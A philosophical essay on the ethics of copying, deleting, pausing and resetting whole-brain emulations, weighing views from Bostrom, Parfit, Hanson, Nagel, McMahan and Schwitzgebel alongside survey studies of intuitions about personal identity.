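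Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that identical brains in identical states each have a separate experience. He calls this view Duplication and its rival, on which there is only one experience, Unification. His main argument concerns someone deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds that very hard to believe. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere.

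There is also a good argument for the opposite view, that repeating a computation doesn't add a person. Suppose two flat clockwork computers run the same mind, with each gear in one turning in time with the matching gear in the other. If someone presses the machines together and glues each gear to its match, the result is one computer with thick gears, and it seems silly to say that it holds two people because its gears are thick. But the glue hasn't changed any step of the calculation so, the argument goes, there was only one person before the gluing too.

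In a contrasting example, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires and splits every wire lengthwise. He concludes that a second stream of experience must begin when somebody slides a sheet of insulation between the halves, because neither imagining a line down the middle of a wire nor moving halves that already work independently to opposite ends of the room would create one. Before that, current could flow around a blockage in one half through the other. Afterwards, each half would respond separately if its inputs changed.

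By the same test, the glue in the clockwork example matters because it stops one machine from carrying on when the other jams. Bostrom can therefore agree that the glued machine holds one mind and still count two before the gluing. The drawback is that the number of headaches depends partly on what the machines would have done if something had gone wrong, even when nothing did. He also argues that some half-separated or unreliable computers would contain a fractional number of experiences, which will strike many people as stranger than either simple answer.

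The dispute would hardly arise for most ems, because two copies of Ana that receive different invoices stop being identical almost at once. It seems doubtful that a thousand bored copies would amount to little more than one because they remain nearly identical, as someone persuaded by the clockwork argument might argue. Two strangers with very similar toothaches have two toothaches, and nobody would sympathize with them less because of the similarity.

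The dispute matters more where owners run ems in exact synchrony, as the firm with three machines does. On Bostrom's view, the firm's safety precaution triples whatever the em suffers, whereas on the other view the firm could add a million machines without making the situation morally worse.

### What people say about duplicated persons

Parfit thought it would be "intolerable" to deny that two bodies living at opposite ends of the earth were different people. Weaver and Turri tested whether ordinary people agree. They ran six online experiments, each with 100 to 154 US residents, about a man named Derek. In most of the stories, a teletransporter scans Derek's body on Earth and rebuilds it on Venus and Mars at the same time. Participants then chose the best description of what had happened.

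| What happens in the story | Share who said that Derek himself did both things |
|---|---|
| He appears on both planets and hugs his wife on one and his mother on the other | 70% |
| Doctors put half of his brain into each of two new bodies, which hug his wife and his mother | 73% |
| He fetches clothes, or his children, from both planets | 78% |
| He first rests on both planets for a second, an hour or a week | 80% |
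| During a week's rest, his weight changes on both planets | 77% |
| A shorter story gives the exact time of each event | 70% |

Participants weren't agreeing with everything. When Derek travelled only to Venus and a delivery person visited his mother, 86% of them said that he had hugged his wife and that someone else had hugged his mother.

These results count against the claim that everyone finds it absurd for one person to be in two places. But the last four stories all end with a single man stepping out on Earth, holding something from Venus and something from Mars. Parfit allowed that a reunion makes people inclined to speak of one person, as in his example of a student who splits his mind during an exam, tries two methods at once, and then rejoins the halves to write down the answer. Only the first two stories leave two Dereks in existence, and in those his wife and mother greet both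 men as Derek, which may have influenced participants. Unlike Ana, the original Derek doesn't stay at home and carry on as before in any of the stories.

Woike and colleagues' participants were more divided. Many identified with both people who came out of the accident, but more rejected the idea, and people on each side felt strongly. Participants were more willing to say that they had become two people when one successor had the memories and the other the personality, so that neither had a better claim to be the original person. Exact copies would also have equally good claims, which may be why Weaver and Turri's participants so often chose both.

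Some respondents may also have been using "same person" loosely, as when people say that a man is not the same person he was as a boy. *One—But Not the Same* distinguishes this sense from being one and the same individual. Weaver and Turri did ask where Derek was as well as whether he was the same person, which leaves less room for this confusion. They acknowledge that they did not test decades of separation, a hundred copies, or copies whose beliefs and preferences drift apart, all of which could easily happen with ems.

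None of this shows how reluctant people would be to copy an em. Derek presses the button himself, for his own convenience, and both men who step out seem content. Nobody asked participants whether copying had harmed him, or whether it would have been wrong to copy him in his sleep. Someone who thinks both men are Derek might conclude that copying is harmless, since it only lets him get more done, or that whoever copies him without asking has taken Derek himself and put him to work. The belief could also make people careless about what happens to either man, because if one died on Venus, Derek would still be alive on Mars.

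## Ending a copy: death, or a day not remembered

Spurs, the copies made for a single short task, do most of the work in Hanson's em economy. He estimates that using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three. But nobody gets better at the job, because whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends.

Many spurs would last only about an hour. Hanson's reasoning, which Scott Alexander quotes in his Slate Star Codex post *Book Review*, is that a person's mental performance drops by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. An hour of work therefore requires a six-minute break, which a spur that ends after an hour never takes.

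Hanson expects ems to be comfortable with all this. He writes that they will see the end of a spur "not as 'death,' but as a part of them they choose not to remember". This forecast about what ems will believe could come true even if the belief were false. There is also an argument that the belief is true.

### The forgotten party

Alexander's Slate Star Codex review refers doubters to an essay by Hanson called "Is Forgotten Party Death?" Suppose a woman drinks so much at a party that she remembers none of it the next day. She may be embarrassed, but nobody would say that she had died, or that somebody else had died in her place. Using the same comparison, someone could argue about Ana's spur, which starts at nine and ends at five, as follows:

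1. Forgetting an evening is not death.
2. The woman keeps everything she remembered before the party and loses only the evening.
3. When the spur ends, Ana keeps everything she remembered at nine and lacks only the spur's day.
4. So the end of the spur is not death either.

AgentME, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, makes a similar case in steps. If the copy and the original merged at the end of the task into one self with both sets of memories, the copy would have nothing to fear. If there were too many copies for anyone to keep all their memories, somebody could first erase everything each copy remembered since the copying, much as a blackout would. The original would then already have every memory the copy had left, so merging them would add nothing, and one might as well delete the copy instead.

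Nobody knows whether ems could merge. One participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion, suggests merging one copy's memories into another instead of deleting the copy, but admits that this may not be feasible. The argument doesn't depend on whether ems could merge, since the merger only makes the last step feel small. Its weak point is winding the copy back. Someone who thinks the copy survives this, because the same program is still running, can object when the program stops, while someone who thinks it doesn't survive has no reason to accept the second step.

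In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes his own experience of taking sleeping pills that let him stay awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. During that half-hour he was on what he calls a "psychological branch-line". He remembered his past as usual, but nobody would later remember what he was thinking. If he solved a practical problem in that time, he had to write himself a letter and leave it where he was bound to see it. He once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

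Nobody thinks the pills killed Parfit, which supports Hanson's view. But Parfit concluded that his relation to the man who would wake up was, in some respects, like a relation to another person. So his example can make ending a spur seem better, but it can also make forgetting seem worse.

A spur's report to Ana works like the letter under the razor, but some spurs couldn't send a report. Hanson imagines two ems who each put a spur into a "safe" that outputs only a single yes or no. One em could then learn that it would agree with the other if it knew the other's secret, without learning the secret. Nothing else the two spurs thought or felt in the safe would reach anyone.

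### No morning after

Parfit woke up the next day, whereas the spur, at five to five, has no next day to expect. Step 3 is accurate from Ana's point of view. But the spur has Ana's memories up to nine and its own memories of the day, and in five minutes it will stop thinking. Whether it can take any comfort in Ana's evening depends on who the spur is.

If a person survives only as long as one brain or one running process does, the comparison fails. The woman's brain keeps working after the party, so she loses only an evening, but the spur's process stops, so the spur dies. A writer for Exolymph (2016) objects in the same way to another of Hanson's examples, in which uploaded soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death and their commanders need only fear losing the hardware. The writer replies that when such a soldier dies "that is still a death", and finds this so obvious that they ask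 readers what they are missing. Many people would probably also see it as a death.

If the spur and Ana are the same person, the comparison works well, because that person has lost eight hours out of a long life, as the woman did. Hanson's phrase about choosing not to remember also makes most sense on this view, because the person who chooses is the one who forgets.

On Nozick's theory, Ana is probably the one who continues, because she has been running all along. The spur is then a new person who began at nine with Ana's memories and stops existing at five. The woman at the party, by contrast, has only one possible successor.

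The ties that matter to Parfit hold only in part. The spur at four o'clock has nearly the same character as Ana at six, but none of its new memories or intentions will reach her. Parfit on his branch-line was in much the same position with respect to himself at breakfast. So a follower of Parfit should treat the two cases much alike. That still leaves open whether both are harmless or both are somewhat bad. (The cases are not quite the same. A forgotten party can leave a hangover, or a vague dislike of somebody, and the spur leaves Ana with nothing of the kind.)

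A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, tries to rule out the first view by arguing that anyone who doesn't identify with their copies has no reason to identify with their future self either. But my future self will remember today, or at least will be the way he is partly because of it. By the evening, Ana is the way she would have been if the spur had never run, apart from whatever she learns from its report. The spur could identify warmly with Ana and still mind that she won't remember its day.

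There is also reason to be wary of what ems would say about ending copies, because no em remembers being a spur that ended. Alexander's Slate Star Codex review describes an em that goes on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. The em on holiday remembers going to sleep many times and always waking up to another holiday. Each copy has the same memories, but then has its first and only day at work. Experienced ems would be telling the truth if they said that making spurs had never harmed them, but the deleted spurs could not say whether they had been harmed.

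The comparison also gets weaker as the copies live longer. The same review mentions a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one, picked at random, disappear. If the copies separated ten years earlier, each disappearance erases ten years of a separate life, including friendships and perhaps a marriage. Someone who thinks all the copies are one person could still deny that anybody has died, but they would have to compare the loss to ten years of amnesia, which most people would regard as a catastrophe. Hanson says it isn't clear whether copies stop being the same person gradually or at a definite point as they grow apart.

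### What an eight-hour copy loses

It may not matter much whether we call the end of a spur "death". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death describes an imaginary machine, HAL 1.01, that has nearly all the psychological attributes of a person. The ordinary concept of life doesn't settle whether HAL 1.01 would die if somebody switched it off. It is also unclear whether a creature has died if its life stops and later starts again, since that almost never happens outside thought experiments. We can ask how much worse off the spur is without deciding whether it has died.

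One common way to measure this is to compare the life it had with the life it would otherwise have had:

$$\text{harm} = V(\text{life without the ending}) - V(\text{life with the ending})$$

Here $V$ is how good a life as a whole is for the one who lives it. Each good hour counts as one unit. If the owner ends the spur at five but would otherwise have kept it running for another forty years of its own time, the spur loses about 350,000 units. If the owner would have ended it at six anyway, it loses one. If it would have been tortured for the rest of its existence, the loss is negative, so ending it at five is better for it.

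Hanson mentions slow retirement as an alternative. He says this is very cheap, but he also says the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so an hour of experience costs the same at any speed. Running a retired spur slowly only spreads its hours over more calendar time. Hanson thinks the whole em era might last a year or two. A spur retired for two years at a thousandth of human speed would experience less than 18 more hours. By this measure, ending the spur instead of retiring it takes away less than a day of experience.

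The reasoning that makes the harm so small must be flawed, because it implies that an owner could reduce the harm of any ending as much as he liked by arranging for another soon afterwards. By the same reasoning, a murderer could claim to have done little harm because a second murderer was about to kill the victim anyway.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a reason not to accept the small figures. He argues that death is bad because it deprives us of the good things in life, even though we are not there to miss them. He suggests that dying can be a misfortune even at an age nobody outlives, because people experience their future as open-ended despite the natural limit on human life. The spur remembers decades of life as Ana, in which each day led to another. On Nagel's view, its owner's plan to run it for only eight hours doesn't make its loss small, just as the human lifespan doesn't make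 ours small. The spur is deprived of about as much as Ana would be if she died.

Nagel's view has an awkward consequence of its own. If what makes death bad is the amount of good life it takes away, a newborn's death should be worse than a twenty-year-old's, and many people think it is the other way round. The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains why. In his view, we should discount each part of the lost future by how weakly the victim was tied to it at the time of death:

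$$\text{harm} = \int_{t_0}^{T} r(t)\,v(t)\,dt$$

Here $t_0$ is the moment of the ending, $T$ is when the life would otherwise have stopped, $v(t)$ is how good life would have been at time $t$, and $r(t)$ is the strength of the victim's ties to that time, on a scale from 0 to 1. A newborn has no plans and will remember nothing of its first week, so its $r$ is tiny. If $r$ were 0.05 throughout, losing eighty good years would count as losing four. For an adult with $r$ at 0.8, losing forty good years would count as losing thirty-two.

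At five o'clock the spur is eight hours old, but by McMahan's test it is an adult rather than a newborn, because it knows what it wants to do next week, would remember today, and would have nearly the same character tomorrow. It would therefore be a mistake to treat ending it as less serious because of its age.

The spur has strong ties of character and memory to Ana's future as well as its own. If those ties count, the spur loses one future it cares about but keeps an interest in another. McMahan would probably not count them, because he thinks a person's concern for their own future is based on the continued working of the same brain. Someone who kept his discount but dropped his view about brains would find the end of a spur much less bad than an ordinary death.

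The last approach holds that death is bad because it leaves people's wishes unfulfilled. If the spur wants its daughter to grow up happy, the roof repaired and the invoices finished, Ana can look after the daughter and the roof, and the spur has finished the invoices. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *What counts as death*, reports feeling roughly this way about teleportation. He cares about his projects, his relationships and how he and the world will affect each other, and strict questions of identity don't seem relevant to those. He suspects that he fears death less than most people do. An em with his outlook might have few regrets about ending at five.

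But people often want to be there themselves. The spur may want to see its daughter's face tomorrow morning, and Ana seeing her won't satisfy that wish unless the spur thinks of Ana as itself. It may also have formed wishes during the day that Ana doesn't share. If it decided to apologize to its sister, the apology will never happen unless it can put that decision in its report.

The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished between wishes that give us a reason to go on living and wishes that apply only if we are alive. Someone may want a good dinner tonight if they are still alive, without wanting to stay alive for the dinner. If a spur had only wishes of the second kind, ending it would frustrate none of them, so on this approach it would not be harmed. Nagel and McMahan would still count its ending as a harm, because it would lose whatever good hours it might have had.

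### If every copy goes

Now suppose the owner erases Ana and all her files at the same moment as the spur. Whether this is worse for the spur depends on what part of it would have survived in Ana.

| How we measure the loss | Owner ends the spur, Ana carries on | Owner erases Ana and every file too |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with what would have happened | Anything from minutes to decades, depending on the owner's other plans | The same for the spur, plus whatever Ana would have had |
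| Deprivation of an open-ended future | Large | Just as large for the spur, and large for Ana as well |
| Future discounted by ties, if only the spur's own process counts | Large, because the spur is an adult | No change for the spur |
| Future discounted by ties, if Ana's future counts too | Much smaller | Close to an ordinary death |
| Frustrated wishes | The wish to be there, and any wishes formed that day | Almost every wish the spur has |

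The harm done by ending copies can depend heavily on whether each copy is a separate person. Suppose Ana has a thousand spurs running, which would normally be ended that evening. If each is a separate person, ending them causes a thousand deaths, and erasing Ana as well adds one more, so deleting everyone is hardly worse than what happens on an ordinary evening. If they are all Ana, ending the spurs means that one woman forgets 8,000 hours of work, and nearly all the harm comes from erasing the rest of her, because only then does she die.

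I think most people would find full deletion much worse than the end of a spur. When one of Ana's spurs ends, her daughter still has a mother and her colleagues still have a colleague. The only ones who knew the spur as a separate person may be the other spurs on its team, and Hanson expects teams in mass-labour markets to start together, socialize mainly among themselves, and end or retire together. Full deletion would leave Ana's daughter without a mother, as a human death would, and everyone already understands that kind of loss.

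Other people's grief is separate from harm to the spur, however. A hermit whom nobody misses can lose as much by dying as a man with a large family. People who judge harm by the number of mourners could overlook the harm to many spurs.

One can also value a person as a store of information. A reader of Caplan's Econlib post suggested defending cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, by arguing that a person's characteristic data is worth saving, without appealing to identity or the avoidance of death. By that standard, ending a spur loses one day of data about Ana, mostly invoices, while full deletion loses all the data about her.

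### Spurs that object

In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the journalist Ronald Bailey quotes Hanson comparing ems with other software. Erasing the last copy of a valuable program might be an enormous loss, but erasing one of many copies is a minor one. Similarly, erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, but people could usually see deleting a copy made a few hours ago as "a rather small loss", a claim to which Bailey first responds, "Really?"

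The comparison with software holds for what the owner loses. A firm that erases one copy of a spreadsheet program can still do its accounts, and a firm that ends one spur can start another tomorrow from the same file. But if an em is conscious, ending it is also a loss to the em, whereas a spreadsheet program has nothing to lose. The owner's loss doesn't measure the em's, just as the rather small loss to a slave owner who could buy a replacement cheaply didn't measure what the slave lost by dying.

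Bailey objects that each spur would be a fully aware emulation of a human brain, with its own identity. *Reason* reports that Hanson doesn't expect spurs to resist their end, but Bailey sees a "huge potential source of conflict". He concedes that a spur would have little chance to work out how to rebel, because the em that creates it gives it only as much energy and computing time as the task needs.

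That answer addresses whether a revolt would succeed, but not Bailey's worry about awareness, because a prisoner who can't escape has not agreed to stay. It also makes acceptance hard to observe. If spurs have no time or means to resist, a contented one and a horrified one will both hand over the same invoices and stop at five. The only way to tell them apart might be to let spurs say what they think before they end and to keep the recordings, which an owner who preferred not to know could choose not to do.

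Hanson expects spurs to interact mostly with other spurs, though, so unhappy ones might find each other. He also expects most views of virtual spaces to leave spurs out unless somebody asks to see them, which would make it easier for everyone else to overlook a complaint.

A participant in *Superintelligence 18* makes a different point against em copies who complain of mistreatment. Anyone who says that a nearly identical copy is oppressing them comes close to admitting that they would oppress others in the same position. This argument has some merit. Ana's spur knows exactly why Ana started it, because it remembers making the decision, and it would have done the same. That may give it less right to be indignant, but it doesn't reduce what the spur loses.

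Hanson also expects human discomfort to carry little weight. According to Reason, he suggests that humans may "be mocked for their squeamishness regarding em death". Such mockery is quite likely in a society where most adults have made thousands of spurs, just as people who work in slaughterhouses or operating theatres can be impatient with visitors who feel faint. But being used to something doesn't show that it is acceptable. Although a visitor who faints at surgery has misjudged what is happening to the patient, one who feels sick in a slaughterhouse may understand perfectly well what is happening to the animals.

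### Why most ems might accept it anyway

Even if Bailey is right about most human beings, most ems might still come to accept the end of their spurs. Alexander argues in his Slate Star Codex review that at least some ems will see going to sleep and not waking up as just a way of handing over to another version of themselves. These ems will tend to volunteer for short jobs that end with deletion, and the others will fall behind economically.

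A small example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 1% of the people scanned are willing to make copies that end. Each unwilling em runs as a single instance, and each willing one runs as a thousand. If $a$ is the share of scanned people who are willing and $n$ is the number of instances each of them runs, the share of running ems who are willing is

$$a' = \frac{an}{an + (1-a)} = \frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99} \approx 0.91$$

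A view held by one person in a hundred is now held by nine ems in ten, although nobody has changed their mind. This selection pressure would be strong, because employers who use spurs cut their costs by half or more. Wages would already be close to the cost of hardware, so an em that refused to make spurs would struggle to compete on price. Hanson also expects most wages to go to copies of only about a thousand people. Employers could be selective because they would have billions of humans to choose from.

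Someone may be willing to make spurs without being willing to be one. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* predicts that it will be easy to find people who consent to copying with almost no assurances about what happens to the copy, and gives egoists who don't identify with their copies as the obvious example. Such an egoist would make a terrible spur. He agrees to the copying because he doesn't care what happens to the copy, but the copy is also an egoist and cares what happens to itself. Employers would soon notice that his spurs try to avoid being ended. They would prefer ems who are willing beforehand and whose copies stay willing until the end.

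Another participant in the same discussion doubts that selection could go very far. Unless somebody alters it, an emulation keeps all the evolved traits of a human brain, including strong safeguards against sacrificing oneself for nothing. People evolved to make sacrifices for relatives, status, or favours in return, but pure self-sacrifice is rare. This is a good reason to expect many ems to dread their end, at least at first. But employers could still select the people who dread it least, and an em persuaded by the forgotten-party argument won't regard its end as a sacrifice.

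Self-sacrifice also has different evolutionary effects when copies come from one source. A human who dies childless for a cause passes on none of the traits that led him to do it, but a spur that ends on schedule leaves its source file intact, and its good conduct may lead to another thousand copies of that file the next day. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures on related emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is similar, because the queen, if she survives, goes on producing bees like her.

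None of this requires ems to be right. The Slate Star Codex review says that whether deletion really is harmless is almost irrelevant to the forecast. But then the fact that ems accept it is very poor evidence that it is harmless. Evidence favours a claim only if we would be more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. Here the ratio is close to one:

$$\frac{P(\text{most ems accept ending} \mid \text{ending is harmless})}{P(\text{most ems accept ending} \mid \text{ending is harmful})} \approx 1$$

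Employers would copy the ems who accept being ended, whether that is death or only a day not remembered. If a trillion ems agree because they are copies of a few hundred willing people, their agreement adds little to the opinions of those few hundred.

Acceptance could still do spurs some good. A spur that isn't afraid has a better last hour than one that is. If it has no wish to go on after five, its end frustrates no such wish. And if it truly agreed in the morning and still agrees in the afternoon, it may have no complaint against Ana. But acceptance can't give back the hours the spur would have lived. A soldier may charge a machine gun calmly because he is sure he will wake up in paradise, but his certainty has no bearing on whether there is a paradise. Likewise, if a spur is calm because it believes it will carry on as Ana, whether it loses anything depends on whether that belief is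 true.

In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson writes that he "cannot confidently say" people are wrong if they are appalled by such a world, study the details and still want to disown their likely descendants. Whose standard should count when humans and ems disagree is a separate problem. The practical difficulty for the spurs themselves is that nobody copies the ems most likely to object to ending.

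## Pausing, rebooting and resetting

Instead of deleting an em, an owner can slow it down, pause it and restart it later, or reset it to an earlier saved state. Some of these are milder than deletion, and most people would probably think they all are.

### Slower, or stopped for a while

Slowing Ana down erases none of her past, but it may reduce how much she experiences in the future, depending on how much computing she will get. If she will run for the same number of computing steps either way, running at a hundredth of her usual speed only spreads the same thoughts over a hundred times as many years. If the machine will shut down on a fixed date, she loses 99% of what she would have experienced by then.

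A slow em also spends more calendar time exposed to accidents. Suppose that every year carries the same small risk $\lambda$ of something destroying the data centre and all its backups. An em that runs at $s$ times human speed can then expect to experience

$$\frac{s}{\lambda} \text{ years}$$

before it happens. At a risk of 1% a year, that is a hundred years for an em at human speed and about five weeks for an em at a thousandth of it.

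The Slate Star Codex review describes how an em could retire by running more slowly. If an em costs $100 a year to run at full speed, one with $10 in savings could live indefinitely on 1% interest by slowing down a thousandfold. It would experience a week every twenty years. But Alexander expects that a war would probably destroy the data centre within a couple of the em's own minutes.

Slowing an em also separates it from everyone who runs faster. At a hundredth of human speed, Ana would experience her daughter's first eighteen years as just over two months. In an article on Sandberg's work, Gizmodo asks whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with the world outside. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks in *New in Draft*, a preview of his paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), whether a mind at a hundredth of human speed should get a hundredth of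 a vote and a prison sentence a hundred times as long. Such a mind would experience a ten-year term as about five weeks.

A paused em loses no time, but it could still be harmed by what it missed during the pause, by not being asked first, or by the risk that nobody would restart it.

A pause is closer to general anaesthesia than to sleep, though people might compare it to sleep. An anaesthetised patient often feels that no time has passed, and somebody else decides when the anaesthesia ends. A sleeping brain still dreams, sorts the day's memories and wakes up if the smoke alarm goes off, whereas a paused em does nothing and can't wake itself. The comparison with anaesthesia fails for long pauses. A patient kept unconscious for thirty years would wake up thirty years older, with much of her life gone. Ana would resume with as many years ahead of her as before, though her friends might all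 be dead.

### A file that nobody loads

Suppose Ana's owner pauses her, keeps no other copy and never gets round to restarting her. Thirty years later, the disk has decayed beyond repair, and somebody throws it into a landfill. Something bad has happened to Ana, but it is hard to say when it happened.

The digital mind had her last thought on the day she was paused. For years afterwards, anyone with the right hardware could have restarted her, and she would have been fine. She lost that chance when her file became unreadable, but she wasn't thinking or feeling anything at the time, so she experienced no difference.

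In Dan Simmons's Hyperion novels, executioners seal a convict in a comfortable cell with a device that will kill him at some random moment. They have done their part once they close the door, even though his friends might still get him out. Similarly, an owner who pauses Ana with no plan to restart her puts her at risk that day, though she is lost only if the file later fails. Whether an owner is to blame therefore doesn't depend on whether Ana is harmed. He has wronged her if he leaves the disk to rot, even if a stranger rescues it, but not if he pauses her to move her to a safer building and a freak flood ruins the disk on the way.

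A decaying file may not fail at one clear moment either. Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), asks how much a backup could differ from the original before we should stop treating it as the same person. Small errors seem acceptable, since people change slightly from day to day. With large enough errors, the backup would only resemble the original person. The file might develop small errors, then large ones, before it stopped working.

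Encryption makes it even harder to say whether a file is lost. One reader replying to the forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* imagines that somebody encrypts a mind and then loses the key. The reader argues that if only one key turns the data back into a mind, no information about the mind is missing, because trying every possible key would eventually find the right one. Ana would still be on the disk, but nobody could ever start her, because no real computer could finish that search.

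### Going back to an earlier file

Schwitzgebel's main example in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* is a conscious robot called Shriya, who pays for a yearly backup of her mind. She dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup, and reports that she seemed to fall asleep in March and wake up in August. She has to take her knitting course again. Schwitzgebel compares her to a video-game character who returns to a save point, and wonders whether she has lost part of her life or only forgotten it.

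He then considers older backups. If the backup dated from ten years earlier, she would have lost much more, and if it dated from when she was five, the accident would be far more like an ordinary death. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", and he gives a similar example of an em that is destroyed and then restored without its most recent memories.

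A reset resembles human amnesia, except that it leaves no memories to recover. With amnesia, as with the forgotten party, the brain may keep traces of the missing time, and the memories sometimes come back. One reader of Schwitzgebel's post points out that a restored mind could keep repeating the mistake that destroyed it. The new Shriya, for example, would have no reason to be more careful with parachutes unless somebody told her about the accident.

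She can also argue that she isn't to blame for anything she did in July. If somebody had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, nobody would hold that second Shriya responsible for what the first one did four months later. The real case differs only in that the installation came later.

People might have some sympathy with her. In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues asked 182 people to imagine that they had cheated in an exam a week or a year ago. Half had first read that a person's core identity changes radically around graduation, and half that it hardly changes. Those who had read about radical change thought they deserved less punishment for the year-old offence, but what people had read made no difference for the week-old one. The new Shriya's case is different, though, because she has gone back to how she was before July rather than changed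 since then.

*New in Draft* considers two ways to measure how close a loss like Shriya's comes to death. One measures how different the dead person was from the replacement, and the other also counts the time they spent apart, even if they hardly changed. Suppose two copies split twenty years ago and lived almost identical lives, each with a spouse. If one died, the other's existence would not console her widower, because he loved her in particular. By both measures, resetting a single working day causes a small loss. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, reach a similar conclusion about a being that splits into five. If somebody kills one of the five after ten minutes, they write, it seems "less of a tragedy" than the death of someone unique.

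People might be less careful with minds that have backups. Schwitzgebel imagines a fire in which firefighters can save either two humans or Shriya and her companion Alaleh, who both have backups from seven months ago. He thinks they should probably save the humans. But if rescuers always did so, being impossible to replace would become a kind of privilege. He also thinks that deleting Shriya's backup would wrong her, even if she never needed it, because it would put her at risk.

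### The same eight hours

Suppose Ana is a digital mind whose owner stops her at five in the afternoon, and all that is left of her is the file he saved at nine that morning. Many people would say he has killed her if he never loads the file, but they would probably say he has restarted her if he does, even though the eight hours since the save are lost in both cases.

The best argument for a real difference between restarting Ana's file and storing it forever is that a restart lets someone go on with Ana's life. That person has Ana's memories and plans, and goes home to Ana's daughter. A measure of lost time doesn't capture this difference, but it is reasonable to care about it.

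But the difference comes from loading the file, which the owner may not do at once. He might stop Ana on Monday, intending to leave her off, and change his mind on Thursday. Anyone who called it a killing on Monday night would then have to take that back, or say that he killed Ana and replaced her with somebody else. People sometimes do take it back, as when a swimmer whom everyone thought had drowned starts breathing again. However, the swimmer who recovers is the one who went under, whereas the Ana who starts on Thursday never worked on Monday.

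The best argument against a real difference is that the owner could load the morning file on a second machine either before or after he stops the first.

| When he loads the nine o'clock file | Lost time | What people would probably call it |
|---|---|---|
| 16:59, a minute before he stops Ana | 8 hours | Ending one of two copies |
| 17:01 | 8 hours | Resetting her |
| A year later | 8 hours | Reviving her from a backup |
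| Never | 8 hours | Killing her |

In both of the first two rows, the Ana who has worked all day has the same last minute, and none of her memories of the day reach the Ana on the other machine. It is hard to believe that starting a program two minutes earlier, on a machine she may know nothing about, could determine whether she dies. Nozick would have to accept something like this, because on his theory a person's survival can depend on whether a rival exists.

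If the timing doesn't matter, resetting the Ana who worked all day is as bad for her as ending her while a copy carries on. Someone who thinks a person lasts only as long as one running process should see both as deaths, while someone who thinks Ana lives on in anyone with her memories and character should worry about neither, apart from the lost day.

So people who think it matters whether anybody loads the file are responding to a real difference. But if the owner loads it either way, people who condemn "deleting Ana and starting a new copy" but accept "restarting Ana" are judging the wording rather than the loss.

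### Whether people think memory loss ends a person

Bernard Williams suggested that people's judgments about survival depend on how the story is told, and *Intuitions about personal identity*, by Nichols and Bruno, gives good evidence that he was right. In one of their studies, as Tierney and colleagues describe it, more than 80% of participants rejected the idea that a future person could be them without having any of their memories. In another, participants imagined that an operation would permanently remove their memories, thoughts and personality traits, and that doctors would then give them a series of painful injections. They overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain".

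The first result suggests that wiping all Ana's memories would end her, and the second suggests that she would still be there to suffer. A reset to nine o'clock wipes only one day, so both results suggest that most people would say she survives it. The story about injections also involves a body that stays in place throughout, whereas an em may have no body. When Rips and colleagues told people that somebody had moved Jack's brain into a robot, participants tended to say that it was still Jack only if the brain kept his memories.

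Which memories are lost also matters. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that each removed one thing from a person's mind. Participants rated how much each pill would change the person, from 0% ("the same person as before") to 100% ("completely different now").

| What the pill removes | Average change |
|---|---|
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20% |
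| Memories of commuting to work | 22% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64% |
| Traumatic memories | 66% |

Memories of a day spent on invoices are more like memories of a commute than memories of childhood. People thought that forgetting all their commutes would change a person less than curing their short sight, which scored 32%. But if Ana's father died at noon, a reset at five would remove a memory that most people think matters a great deal.

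In another of their experiments, 148 Americans read about a man called Jim who had a partial brain transplant. They rated whether the patient was still Jim on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 3.7 if he lost his memories of his own life and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience. So even when he lost his memories, people on average leaned slightly towards agreeing that he was still Jim. By this standard, people would find a reset most serious if it undid a change of character. An em that had become much kinder over ten years would lose more in a reset than one that had spent ten years checking invoices and kept the same character.

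Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016), in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, doubt that such ratings measure what they seem to, because the usual experiments may not distinguish becoming a different individual from remaining the same one but greatly changed. They also report evidence that people don't require psychological continuity for someone to remain the same individual.

None of these studies asked about resetting a digital mind, but a test would be easy to run. One group could read that Ana's owner deletes her at five o'clock and starts a new copy from that morning's file. A second group could read that he restarts her from that morning's file. Since both describe the same operation, any difference between the groups' answers would come from the wording. A third group could read that he deletes her and leaves the file unused, which would show how much the restart matters to people.

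### Pain that nobody remembers

*An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* begins with a case in which somebody grabs a man called John Smith off the street, scans his brain, tortures him and then restores his mind and body to how they were before the torture. The writer assumes that this is wrong, even though John has no memory of it and no injuries.

John suffered, even though he has lost the memory of it. Losing the memory may even be good for him, because it spares him the nightmares he would have had afterwards. But restoring him does nothing to reduce the pain of the torture, which he had already felt before he was restored. Similarly, if a hospital gave its patients a drug that left them awake, paralysed and in agony during surgery but unable to remember it, nobody would accept that the surgery had been painless.

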